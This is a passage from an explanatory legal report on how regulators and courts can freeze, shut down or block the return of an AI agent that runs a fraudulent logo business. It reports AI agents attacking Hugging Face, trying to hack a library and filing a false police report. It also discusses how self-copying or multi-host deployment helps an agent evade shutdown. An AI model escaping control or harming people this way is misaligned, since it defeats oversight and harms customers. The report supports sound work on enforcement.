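Circle made its big freeze 27 minutes after Monahan's alarm and about an hour after the theft began, with no court involved. The Justice Department went to court afterwards, and by late November it was seeking permanent forfeiture of the $1.1 billion in USDC (Thompson, 2026, *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*). Although this was the fastest response the industry has managed, Binance counted only about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion as frozen or intercepted, which is less than half.

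Ordinary requests take far longer. In AMLBot's $650,000 case, the victim had to file a police report and prepare documents before Tether would act, and the freeze came about a week after the theft. A Milwaukee detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the court order arrived too late. Tether, the Tron blockchain and TRM Labs set up a joint unit to speed up freezes, and it froze more than $450 million. The unit closed quietly in August 2026, hampered by slow responses and poor coordination, according to *테더·트론 T3 범죄단속반, 4억 5,000만 달러 동결하고도 8월 말 조용히 해체됐다* (채, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

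### Tokens with no issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no blacklist. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they converted some of it into bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) could only ask private companies for help with those coins.

A court can still order people to act, most obviously the owner. A judge can order her to transfer the coins to a receiver and jail her for contempt if she refuses. She has a good defence if only the agent holds the key, because courts don't jail people for failing to do the impossible. In a criminal investigation, she might also argue that handing over a key would incriminate her, though courts disagree about that. The LLC can't use this argument because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

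A human criminal can memorise the key to a crypto wallet, but an AI agent's key has to be stored on a machine or with a company that manages keys for its customers. A court can order that company or the agent's hosting firm to hand over what it stores, if the firm is within the court's jurisdiction. With the key, authorities can seize the funds. In June 2021 the FBI used a key, under a warrant, to recover 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers, though it never explained how it got the key.

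Some newer blockchains, and the bridges that carry tokens between them, also have committees with emergency powers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* describes how the board of the Gnosis bridge temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving during a theft in November 2025. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report, the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' key. A court might be able to compel the members of such a council to act if it could identify them. A council is very unlikely to volunteer to override its own network over a logo seller's $5,000.

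### Tornado Cash

The American government has tried to block Tornado Cash, software that nobody could switch off. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit crypto into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides the connection between the two addresses. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the most important ones.

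On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash and its addresses on the sanctions list. OFAC said the mixer had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. Circle blocked USDC at the listed addresses the same day. Tether declined to block its own token there without instructions from law enforcement.

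Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and the exchange Coinbase funded the lawsuit. The sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The case therefore depended on whether a program that nobody controls is property.

The trial judge in Texas decided that Tornado Cash's smart contracts were property. The law firm BCLP explains that he gave heavy weight to OFAC's definition of property. He also found that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because it earned revenue from them.

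The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed him on 26 November 2024. Property has to be something a person can own, and ownership includes being able to keep other people from using it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's (2024) summary of the holding, nobody could do that with these contracts. The developers couldn't change or remove them, and the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from using them.

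OFAC's definition also covered contracts and services, so the government argued that the programs were one or the other. The judges rejected both arguments, according to BakerHostetler (2024). They reasoned that a smart contract with nobody on the other side isn't an agreement, and that the code is a tool, not a service that somebody performs. They no longer had to defer to OFAC's reading, because the U.S. Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference five months earlier in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. They wrote that Congress could fix any gap in the 1977 law.

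The ruling's reasoning on the meaning of "property" is convincing, but it protects only contracts that nobody can alter, so it is narrower than people celebrating it suggested. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the distinction between these contracts and those an operator can still update or disconnect.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this ended the dispute. The trial court disagreed, and in April it declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. A New York jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't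 agree on two other charges.

The sanctions reduced use of the mixer while they lasted. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, found that deposits fell by 68% in the first 30 days, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found a lasting drop in volume and in the variety of users. Use partly recovered in 2024, before the court ruled. The sanctions seem to have deterred people who had something to lose, but not thieves.

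The sanctions had much less effect on the blockchain itself. *SoK* (2022), a study of how Ethereum orders its transactions, looked at relays, the services that pass finished blocks of transactions to the computers that add them to the chain. The operators of four relays said they followed the sanctions, but three of those relays still passed on blocks containing sanctioned transactions. The fourth, Flashbots, passed on none until OFAC updated its list that November, and then failed to filter out the new addresses. Sanctioned transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds to get into a block, compared with 8.87 seconds for other transactions.

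*Van Loon* doesn't protect an AI agent's money. An LLC's ether is its property whichever wallet holds it, so a judge can order the LLC to give it up. The ruling would matter more if an unchangeable program with no owner were paying for an agent's computing. Sanctions of this kind couldn't block the program, so the state would have to act against the firm receiving the payments.

### Four balances over a month

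Suppose the logo seller's LLC has done well and now holds $40,000 in four places. An attorney general has evidence of fraud and gets a court order on day 0. The balances are invented, and the table rests on these assumptions:

- She already knows about every account and address.
- The bank acts on day 1 and the exchange on day 5. The stablecoin issuer acts on day 20, because it insists on a federal order. Nobody produces the key to the wallet.
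- Computing costs $50 a day. The agent pays for it in stablecoins until the issuer freezes them, and then in ether, whose price stays the same.
- The agent earns nothing new and doesn't move money between accounts, and nobody else pays its bills.

| | At the start | Frozen after a day | Frozen after a week | Frozen after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
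| Exchange account | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Stablecoins in the wallet | $7,000 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Ether in the wallet | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $40,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 | $34,000 |
| Left for the agent to spend | | $19,950 | $11,650 | $4,500 |
| Days of computing that would buy | | 399 | 233 | 90 |

After a month, the state has frozen 85% of the original money. This is an excellent result for the customers, but the agent can still run until day 120.

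The issuer's delay matters little here because the agent spends only $50 a day. If the issuer had frozen the stablecoins on day 0, the agent would have run out of ether on day 100, only 20 days sooner. The delay would matter far more if the agent or its owner moved the stablecoins elsewhere as soon as the bank account stopped working.

The result depends much more on the cost of computing and on new sales. At $5 a day, the ether left after a month would last another 990 days. At $50 a day, the agent could run indefinitely by selling one $200 logo every four days to a customer who pays in ether. If it had paid for a year of hosting in advance, it could also keep running for that year with every account frozen. In each case, the attorney general has protected most of the victims' money, but she will have to go to the hosting firm to stop the agent.

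## Stopping the software itself

Dissolving an LLC doesn't switch off its agent's program. The owner and the firm that hosts the server can usually do that, and often so can the company that supplies the AI model. The platform where the agent sells its logos and the registrar that manages its web address can cut the agent off from customers, but they can't stop the program.

| Who | What they can do | How the state can get them to act | Main limit |
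|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Stop the program and delete its files | An injunction, with fines or jail for contempt | The state has to find her, and she may have lost access |
| The hosting firm | Turn off the server and preserve its contents | A complaint under its terms of service, a search warrant or a court order | It controls only its own machines |
| The model supplier | Cancel the access key that lets the agent use the model | A complaint, a court order or, in the EU, a regulator's order | The agent may be able to use another model |
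| The platform | Close the agent's account | A complaint or a court order | The agent may sell elsewhere, and US law shields platforms from some orders |
| The domain registrar | Disable the web address | A court order or a seizure warrant | The server keeps running |

A complaint to one of these firms is often the fastest method. Their terms of service usually forbid fraud and let them suspend a customer who commits it, so they can act within hours and without a court order. But a firm can ignore a complaint, or suspend an honest business because of a false one.

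If the wallet's key is on the server, a hosting firm that wipes the machine could destroy the only copy, and nobody could recover the $5,000 in the wallet. The attorney general should ask the firm to copy the server before switching it off.

A receiver can arrange this most easily because he takes over the LLC's contracts. As the hosting firm's customer, he can tell it to keep a copy and turn the server off. He can cancel the agent's access to the model in the same way. He has no such authority over accounts the founder opened in her own name, unless the judge's order covers her too.

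### When an injunction binds other firms

Suppose there is no receiver. A federal judge orders the LLC to stop trading, nobody at the LLC responds, and the attorney general sends a copy of the order to the hosting firm, which wasn't part of the case. Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines whether the firm has to obey. An injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, as long as they have actual notice of it. Many state courts apply a similar rule. ("Agents" here means people or firms acting for a party, so the rule doesn't bind the software.)

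The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that the rule stops defendants from getting others to do what a court has forbidden the defendants to do. It doesn't let a judge give orders to everyone who might be able to help enforce an order.

Courts have differed on how much an internet firm must do before it counts as an active participant. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an injunction against people who defamed them on the website Ripoff Report, but the site refused to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held that the injunction didn't bind the site's owners because they had done nothing to help the defamers since the judge issued it.

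In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies had a court order against the anonymous operators of a copycat music site. Cloudflare, whose network connected visitors to the site, argued that it was only a passive supplier. The judge held that the order bound Cloudflare because it knew about the order and kept providing its service. The order applied even though the site might have stayed online without Cloudflare.

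The logo seller's hosting firm looks more like Cloudflare, because it keeps supplying the agent with computing power after it receives the order. The model supplier does too, because it answers each new request. A registrar that only leaves an existing web address in place has a better argument that it isn't participating.

The attorney general can avoid this argument by asking for an order addressed to the hosting firm. The judge who shut down Ooki DAO's website issued such an order. Federal judges can also use the All Writs Act, which lets them order outsiders to help carry out a court's decision. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The help can't be unreasonably burdensome, but switching off one customer's server takes little effort.

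Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms an extra defence by stopping courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court refused to make Yelp take down reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. An online marketplace could argue that the same law protects it from an order to remove the agent's listings. A hosting firm would find that argument harder to make, because the order would concern a running program and not just something a user had written.

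Dissolving the LLC first can make it harder to stop the software. A Delaware LLC generally can't be sued after its certificate is cancelled, unless the cancellation is undone. The attorney general should get her injunction before the cancellation, or name the owner personally as a defendant.

### What governments do about botnets

Police and technology companies have more experience than company regulators in stopping unwanted software, mainly from fighting botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

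In 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of a botnet called Waledac. A federal judge in Virginia ordered VeriSign, the American company that runs the registry for all .com addresses, to disable 277 addresses that the operators used to send instructions. The operators had registered many of the addresses through firms in China, but the court could still have them disabled because it had jurisdiction over VeriSign.

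A year later the Justice Department went further against Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. A court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood with one that sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. Within about ten days, signals from infected American computers had fallen by roughly 90%.

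Both operations worked because the infected computers got their instructions from a central source. A government could stop an AI agent the same way if the agent took its instructions from an operator's control panel. If the founder had set up the agent to work without further instructions, the government would have no such channel to take over.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models. Most of the companies had built their models with data they shouldn't have used. The FTC first did this in 2019, in an order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

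Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The words "in part" meant that the company had to delete a model even if it was trained mostly on other material.

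The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement and file a compliance report a year later. For the next twenty years the FTC could demand more reports, copy records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. These powers let the FTC investigate a suspicious statement, but the order didn't require an outside expert to search the company's computers.

In its 2022 report, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had submitted the sworn statements on time. It was still selling face recognition to businesses and governments, using models it said it had trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers. The order removed particular models but left the company free to build new ones.

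WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to do much the same after its Kurbo app collected data from children without their parents' permission. The FTC announced that a court had approved a settlement in March 2022 requiring WW and Kurbo to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data. They had 90 days to comply and confirm this under oath, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

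Neither settlement is known to have required the company to track down copies of its models held by others. Everalbum's order also bound anyone in active concert with the company who knew about the order, but it had no clause specifically covering copies that customers might already have had.

The FTC dealt with this problem in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and have its chief executive certify compliance every year, according to the FTC. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photos and videos, and 60 days to identify everyone who had received them and tell them to delete the files too, according to HIPAA Journal.

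Deletion by a third party depends heavily on its cooperation, and telling it to delete something doesn't prove that it has. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that after the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on the photos and hadn't shared the data with anyone else, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The only public evidence for the deletion, twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, is the company's own statements.

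These cases are useful precedents for an American agency making a company destroy a model, but they are much less useful against the logo seller. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy, didn't answer the complaint, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can force a company to delete a model. In most of the cases the FTC objected to how the company had got its data, while the complaint against the logo agent is about what it did to customers. Rite Aid's case is closer, because the FTC objected to the harm its face recognition caused, but the deletion covered only the images collected for that system and whatever had been developed from them. Destroying a general-purpose model because one customer used it to cheat people would also be excessive if the supplier could cancel that customer's access.

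### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over general-purpose AI models, which can handle many different tasks and which most agents rely on. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a model's provider, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

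A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal or recall so far.

Compliance should be easier to check than under the FTC's orders, because the Commission can test the model instead of relying on a sworn statement. The Act also covers copies, though not very clearly. It defines "withdrawal" as preventing further supply and "recall" as getting a product back from the businesses using it, or disabling it for them. But those definitions apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act doesn't adapt them to models. A provider can disable a model for everyone if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has published the model for download, it can remove it from its website but not retrieve the copies people have already made.

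The Commission's powers were designed for dangers that could affect the whole EU, such as a model that helps people carry out major cyberattacks, and one agent's logo fraud would be far too small to qualify. National authorities can order an individual AI system off the market, but mainly if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so ordinary consumer law would probably help the customers more.

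### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the agents' developer on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI foundation, its operating company, and up to 100 defendants whom the state hasn't yet identified.

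Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants:

- court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance;
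- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- any profits it made from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted each incident once against each of the two defendants, the total would be about $400,000. It could reach billions if the court instead counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled.

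The injunction matters more for stopping agents. Bonta wants to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. He hasn't publicly asked for the company's dissolution or the deletion of its models, although the request for "other equitable relief" could allow him to seek either. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the safeguards OpenAI has added since July. The suit is at an early stage, and no court has decided whether unsafe testing of AI models can be a public nuisance.

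Suing the developer made obvious sense here. The agents had no LLC or bank account of their own, and OpenAI had built the models and was running the tests, so it could switch everything off. But that power is little use unless someone is monitoring the agents, and the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The lawsuit also came too late to stop the attack, which had ended about four months before Bonta filed. It is meant to prevent another attack.

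Campaigners have also targeted AI developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profits joined, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples include an agent that tried to hack a university's digital library and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time on the problem, so the non-profits could plausibly meet it.

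This approach would be harder to use against the supplier of the logo agent's model, because the supplier didn't run the agent, choose its task or take the customers' money. Its best defence would be that it cancelled the agent's access as soon as someone complained. Cancelling access would also give the attorney general most of what she wanted.

### Laws that require an off switch

No American statute in force appears to require AI agents in general to have a way of being shut down. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, because a developer cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. Firms renting out very large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut off a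 customer's resources. SB 53, a narrower California law passed in 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but omits the shutdown requirement.

The sworn ability to terminate in Delaware's draft bill would be a real shutdown duty, but only for companies that joined its trial.

The EU has gone further for some uses. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let a human supervisor interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Selling logos is not on the high-risk list. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them until December 2027.

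Since 2018, financial firms in the EU that trade by algorithm have been required to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. The rule works because each firm needs a licence and trades on exchanges that can also cut it off. It is the best existing model for a law on AI agents that handle money, although it only requires firms to be able to cancel the orders, not to stop the program that placed them.

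The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, similarly required suppliers of smart contracts for sharing data to include a way to stop or interrupt them. Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts would not meet this requirement, though they serve a different purpose and were never covered by it. Two months after the requirement took effect, the Commission proposed scrapping it.

A duty to build an off switch would help most with owners who are honest but careless. An official could ask them to use the switch, and they would find it harder to claim that they can't comply. Fraudsters could ignore the duty, as they ignore the law against fraud.

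### One supplier or three countries

The type of model an agent uses greatly affects how easily anyone can stop it. A closed model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model.

Suppose one logo agent rents a closed model from an American supplier. Another uses an open-weight model and runs a complete copy of itself on rented machines in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

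| | Closed model, one American supplier | Open-weight model, three countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off the model | The supplier | Nobody, except by stopping each machine |
| Firms that must act | One | Three |
| Authorities that may be needed | One American court | One in each country |
| If one firm refuses | The agent keeps working, unless its hosting firm acts | The agent keeps working on that firm's machine |
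| What remains afterwards | The website and the agent's files | The agent's files and any other copies of the model |

With the closed model, cancelling one key stops the agent from deciding what to do next. It could resume if its founder had arranged a second supplier, so the attorney general may have to approach both. She should also close the checkout page, because an ordinary website can keep taking payments without any AI, and customers would be paying for logos that nobody was making.

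Every hosting firm has to act against the other agent, because one remaining machine can run the business. Suppose, as an invented example, that each firm has a 90% chance of acting within a month and that the firms decide independently. The chance that all three act is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten firms it falls to about 35%. Spreading an agent over many hosts therefore makes it harder to stop, even when most of them cooperate.

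An American court can give orders to the German and Singaporean firms only if it has jurisdiction over them, which it may have if they do enough business in the United States. Sending them a copy of the injunction gives them notice but doesn't create jurisdiction. Without jurisdiction, the attorney general would have to either persuade the firms to apply their own terms of service or ask the local authorities for help. Those authorities would want evidence that the agent had broken local law.

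Courts sometimes try to solve this by ordering one firm to act worldwide, but a court in another country may block enforcement. Datalink left Canada and kept selling products based on a rival's trade secrets despite court orders. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google, which had done nothing wrong, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results everywhere. A federal judge in California then ruled that section 230 made the order unenforceable in the United States.

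The most capable open-weight models need expensive chips that few people own, so an agent using one probably has to rent them from a data centre, and freezing its accounts may stop it from paying. A smaller model can run on a good home computer, where the monthly bill is mostly electricity and there is no hosting firm for the authorities to contact. To stop an agent running there, they would have to find the computer and get a warrant to seize it.

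## Preventing a return through a new company

Even after an attorney general has dissolved the logo seller's LLC, emptied its accounts and got the hosting firm to switch off its server, a founder who kept a backup can start the agent again with a new LLC and a new account. The new company owes the old one's customers nothing unless a court decides otherwise. The Sugar Trust and Waters-Pierce also returned through new companies, even though they had refineries and oil depots to transfer.

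Owners of ordinary small businesses also return through new companies, known as phoenix companies. A phoenix company carries on the business of one that its owners have closed, but leaves the debts behind. This can be honest, as when a builder whose firm has failed buys its van at a fair price and tries again. It becomes illegal when the owners close the first company to escape its debts. Britain and Australia have tried for years to stop the illegal kind, with mixed results.

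### What phoenix companies cost

*Insolvency* (Livermore, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, attributes 22% of Britain's £3.8 billion in tax losses for 2022–23, or about £836 million, to phoenix companies. That figure covers only tax that the government gave up on collecting, and excludes losses to unpaid suppliers and to customers who had paid deposits.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Addressing illegal phoenix activity* lists three estimates of the annual cost in Australia: up to A$1.3 billion in 1996, A$1.78–3.19 billion in 2012, and A$2.85–5.13 billion for 2015–16. The estimates come from three different bodies and don't all measure the same thing, so they don't prove that the problem has grown.

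Nobody knows how many phoenix companies there are. Anderson, Ramsay and Welsh (2016), in *Illegal phoenix activity*, gathered all the Australian data they could find and concluded they couldn't give a definitive answer. On the company register, an illegal phoenix looks much like an honest fresh start, because the difference is the owner's intent.

### Banning the director

A British court can ban a person from running companies for up to 15 years, and breaking the ban is a crime. The Insolvency Service obtained 1,153 bans in 2025–26, with an average length of 8.1 years. But the National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024) found that only seven of the 6,274 bans in the previous six years were for phoenixing. The Insolvency Service told the auditors that the offence is narrowly defined and hard to prove. Some of the other banned directors had probably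 phoenixed too, though neither the Insolvency Service nor the tax office knew how many.

Since December 2021 the agency has also been able to investigate directors of companies that dissolved without insolvency proceedings. Only three of the bans in 2025–26 came from such cases. This suggests that bans may rarely follow when an AI agent's company is neglected, because a neglected company is more likely to be removed from the register than formally liquidated.

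Britain has since given the Insolvency Service £25 million over five years for a 50-person phoenix taskforce, which started work in April 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Insolvency Service to use AI to identify rogue directors* reports that the agency's head of investigations doesn't expect it to be enough.

Australia set up its taskforce in 2014. About four years later, the Australian National Audit Office couldn't yet tell whether it had had a substantial effect. The tax office collected A$190 million from phoenix operators in 2017–18, up from A$17 million three years earlier. It collected just over A$190 million in 2025–26 too, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Phoenix Taskforce*, so the early growth seems to have stopped. That is less than 7% of even the lowest estimate of the cost of phoenix activity in 2015–16. Collections also don't show how many people the taskforce deterred,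 which would be the most useful thing to know.

A ban could work well against the logo seller's founder if officials know who she is and she fears prison. American states have no general system for banning company managers, so a judge would have to write the ban into an injunction, as a New York judge did with Wayne LaPierre of the NRA. The ban should cover running the agent through any company or in her own name, not just serving as a director, because an LLC needs no directors. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had obtained a copy of the agent, unless he was acting with her.

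She could also pay someone to stand in for her as a director. The National Audit Office found 29 people who were each a director of more than 2,000 British companies, including one linked to around 50,000. A few may have worked for firms that form companies in bulk, but one person could not supervise that many companies.

### Old names and old debts

British law also bars the recent directors of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from running another business under the same or a similar name for five years, with some exceptions. A director who breaks the rule commits a crime and becomes personally liable for the new company's debts. The rule protects suppliers who might otherwise think they were still dealing with the old firm. It would do little to stop a logo agent, which can create a new name and logo for itself.

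Successor liability lets a company's creditors collect from a new company that takes over its business. In most American states, a company that buys another's assets doesn't take on the seller's debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the parties meant to cheat creditors. Suppose the first LLC owes its customers $12,000, and the founder moves its website, files and customer list to a second LLC for nothing. A court would probably call the second LLC a continuation, and the customers could collect from its new sales.

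Copies make successorship harder to show because the doctrine grew up around property that moves from one company to another. If the founder gives the original files to a receiver and runs a duplicate, the first LLC hasn't lost any files. The customers could still argue that the business had moved if the new company took over the web address and marketplace reviews. An agent restarted under a different owner, without that address or those reviews, would be very hard to call a successor.

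The British tax office can demand money from a successor company as security for future tax. The National Audit Office reports that a 2020 project protected £31 million this way in 103 cases, about £300,000 each, and Livermore says the government wants to protect £250 million by 2026–27. This is the most promising of the British measures for AI agents because it falls on the company, whoever or whatever runs it. A state could require a similar bond from any company that takes customers' money through an AI agent. A $10,000 bond would make each return cost far more than the $249 that Naive charges to set up an LLC. A real objection is that honest founders would have to raise the $10,000 too.

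Australia tries to make directors personally pay their companies' unpaid tax by sending them penalty notices. *Combatting Illegal Phoenixing* (Anderson, Ramsay and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that if the company had reported the tax it owed, the director could defeat the notice by putting the company into liquidation or voluntary administration within 21 days. The notice may therefore not deter a phoenix operator who was already planning to liquidate the company.

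### A number for every director

Australian directors could once hide a string of failed companies by changing the spelling of their name or giving a different date of birth, according to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine. Since November 2021, every director has needed a lifelong identity number, which should connect all of a person's companies.

Australian companies don't yet have to supply their directors' ID numbers to the companies register. They will have to from 1 July 2027, more than five years after directors first needed the numbers, according to *Get ready for new director ID requirements from 1 July 2027*, a notice from ASIC, the corporate regulator. The 2026 law behind this change also lets the regulator ban people for up to three years if they ignore an instruction to apply for a number, and deregister a company over misleading information. According to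 the Parliamentary Library's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Business Registries Stabilisation and Uplift) Bill 2026* (2026), the Law Council of Australia called the deregistration power an "overreach" because a company can give wrong information without knowing it. It is too early to say whether the numbers reduce phoenixing.

London's souvenir shops show why such links matter. The National Audit Office reports that, from 2011 onwards, the British tax office heard that some shops were closing companies before they had to file accounts, then trading through new ones. The tax office opened 44 enquiries over a decade. By March 2020, nine of them had raised £356,877 in total, and nobody had been prosecuted. Most enquiries looked at a single company, and one directorate dropped cases when the company seemed insolvent, even where a little more work would have found the same shop trading through a new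 company.

An attorney general who closes a case when an agent's LLC dissolves could miss the agent's return through a new company. Tracking its web address, server account and wallet would work better. An identity number would help only if a human had to supply one, and Delaware does not assign identity numbers to anyone.

| Countermeasure | The founder returns | A stranger runs a copy | Nobody can find a human |
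|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on directors or operators | Works if she fears punishment | Fails, unless he is helping her | Fails |
| Limit on reusing a name | Costs her the old reputation | Fails | Fails |
| Successor liability | Often works | Usually fails | Can reach the new company's money if the link is clear |
| Security paid in advance | Works if officials spot the link, or if every such company must pay | Works if every such company must pay | The same |
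| Director number | Connects the two companies | Shows no connection | Blocks registration where a director is compulsory |

### Keeping a list of agents

If existing bans work only against humans, a state might try to ban the agent itself, but it would first have to decide what counts as the same agent. The logo seller may share its model with thousands of honest businesses. Its instructions, stored records and account keys distinguish it from them, but the founder can change any of these. A register that stored a digital fingerprint of the agent's files would miss a copy with one altered line.

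Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that two researchers warn AI-run companies could clone themselves to escape accountability. LoPucki raised a similar concern in 2018, crediting Bayern with the observation that an algorithm controlling one company could form others and put more algorithms in charge of them. A court could then dissolve the first company without affecting the others. LoPucki adds that such algorithms could sacrifice themselves without a motive, so the loss of one copy might not deter the rest.

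A register of operators is more practical. Each entry would connect an agent's accounts to a company and to a person responsible for it, much like the "thin" identity that Arbel and colleagues propose for the A-corp. There would be no need to recognise an agent as a copy, because any unregistered agent would be suspicious. The register would be effective only if banks, platforms and model suppliers refused to serve unregistered agents.

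Payment companies already make it harder for merchants they have dropped to return through a new company. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that card processors have dropped for fraud and other reasons. The list includes the owners' names, and processors have to check it before they take on a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years. A founder on the list would have trouble accepting cards through her next LLC, even without a court ban.

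### Choosing another country's company

A state that demands bonds or registration may lose companies to one that doesn't, as other states did when New Jersey relaxed its charter laws. Wyoming already registers DAOs as companies, and Cornish (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, notes that it also has a non-profit form for them. Delaware has its draft bill. Argentina's president wants his country to be the first to host AI-run firms (Lopez, 2026, *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*). The version of the plan described in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) would make human shareholders optional but keep a human liable for the company's debts.

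LoPucki expects competition for charters to end in "no meaningful regulation at all". The new proposals don't quite fit that prediction, since Delaware's includes a committee that can expel operators and Argentina's makes someone liable. The ordinary LLC leaves a bigger gap, because an operator expelled by Delaware's committee could still form one.

Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, suggests requiring companies to disclose their owners and directors so that only humans can be proprietors. A state that did this alone would mostly lose registration fees to other states, so Congress would have to impose the requirement. However, the Treasury recently exempted American companies from the ownership-disclosure law that Congress passed in 2021.

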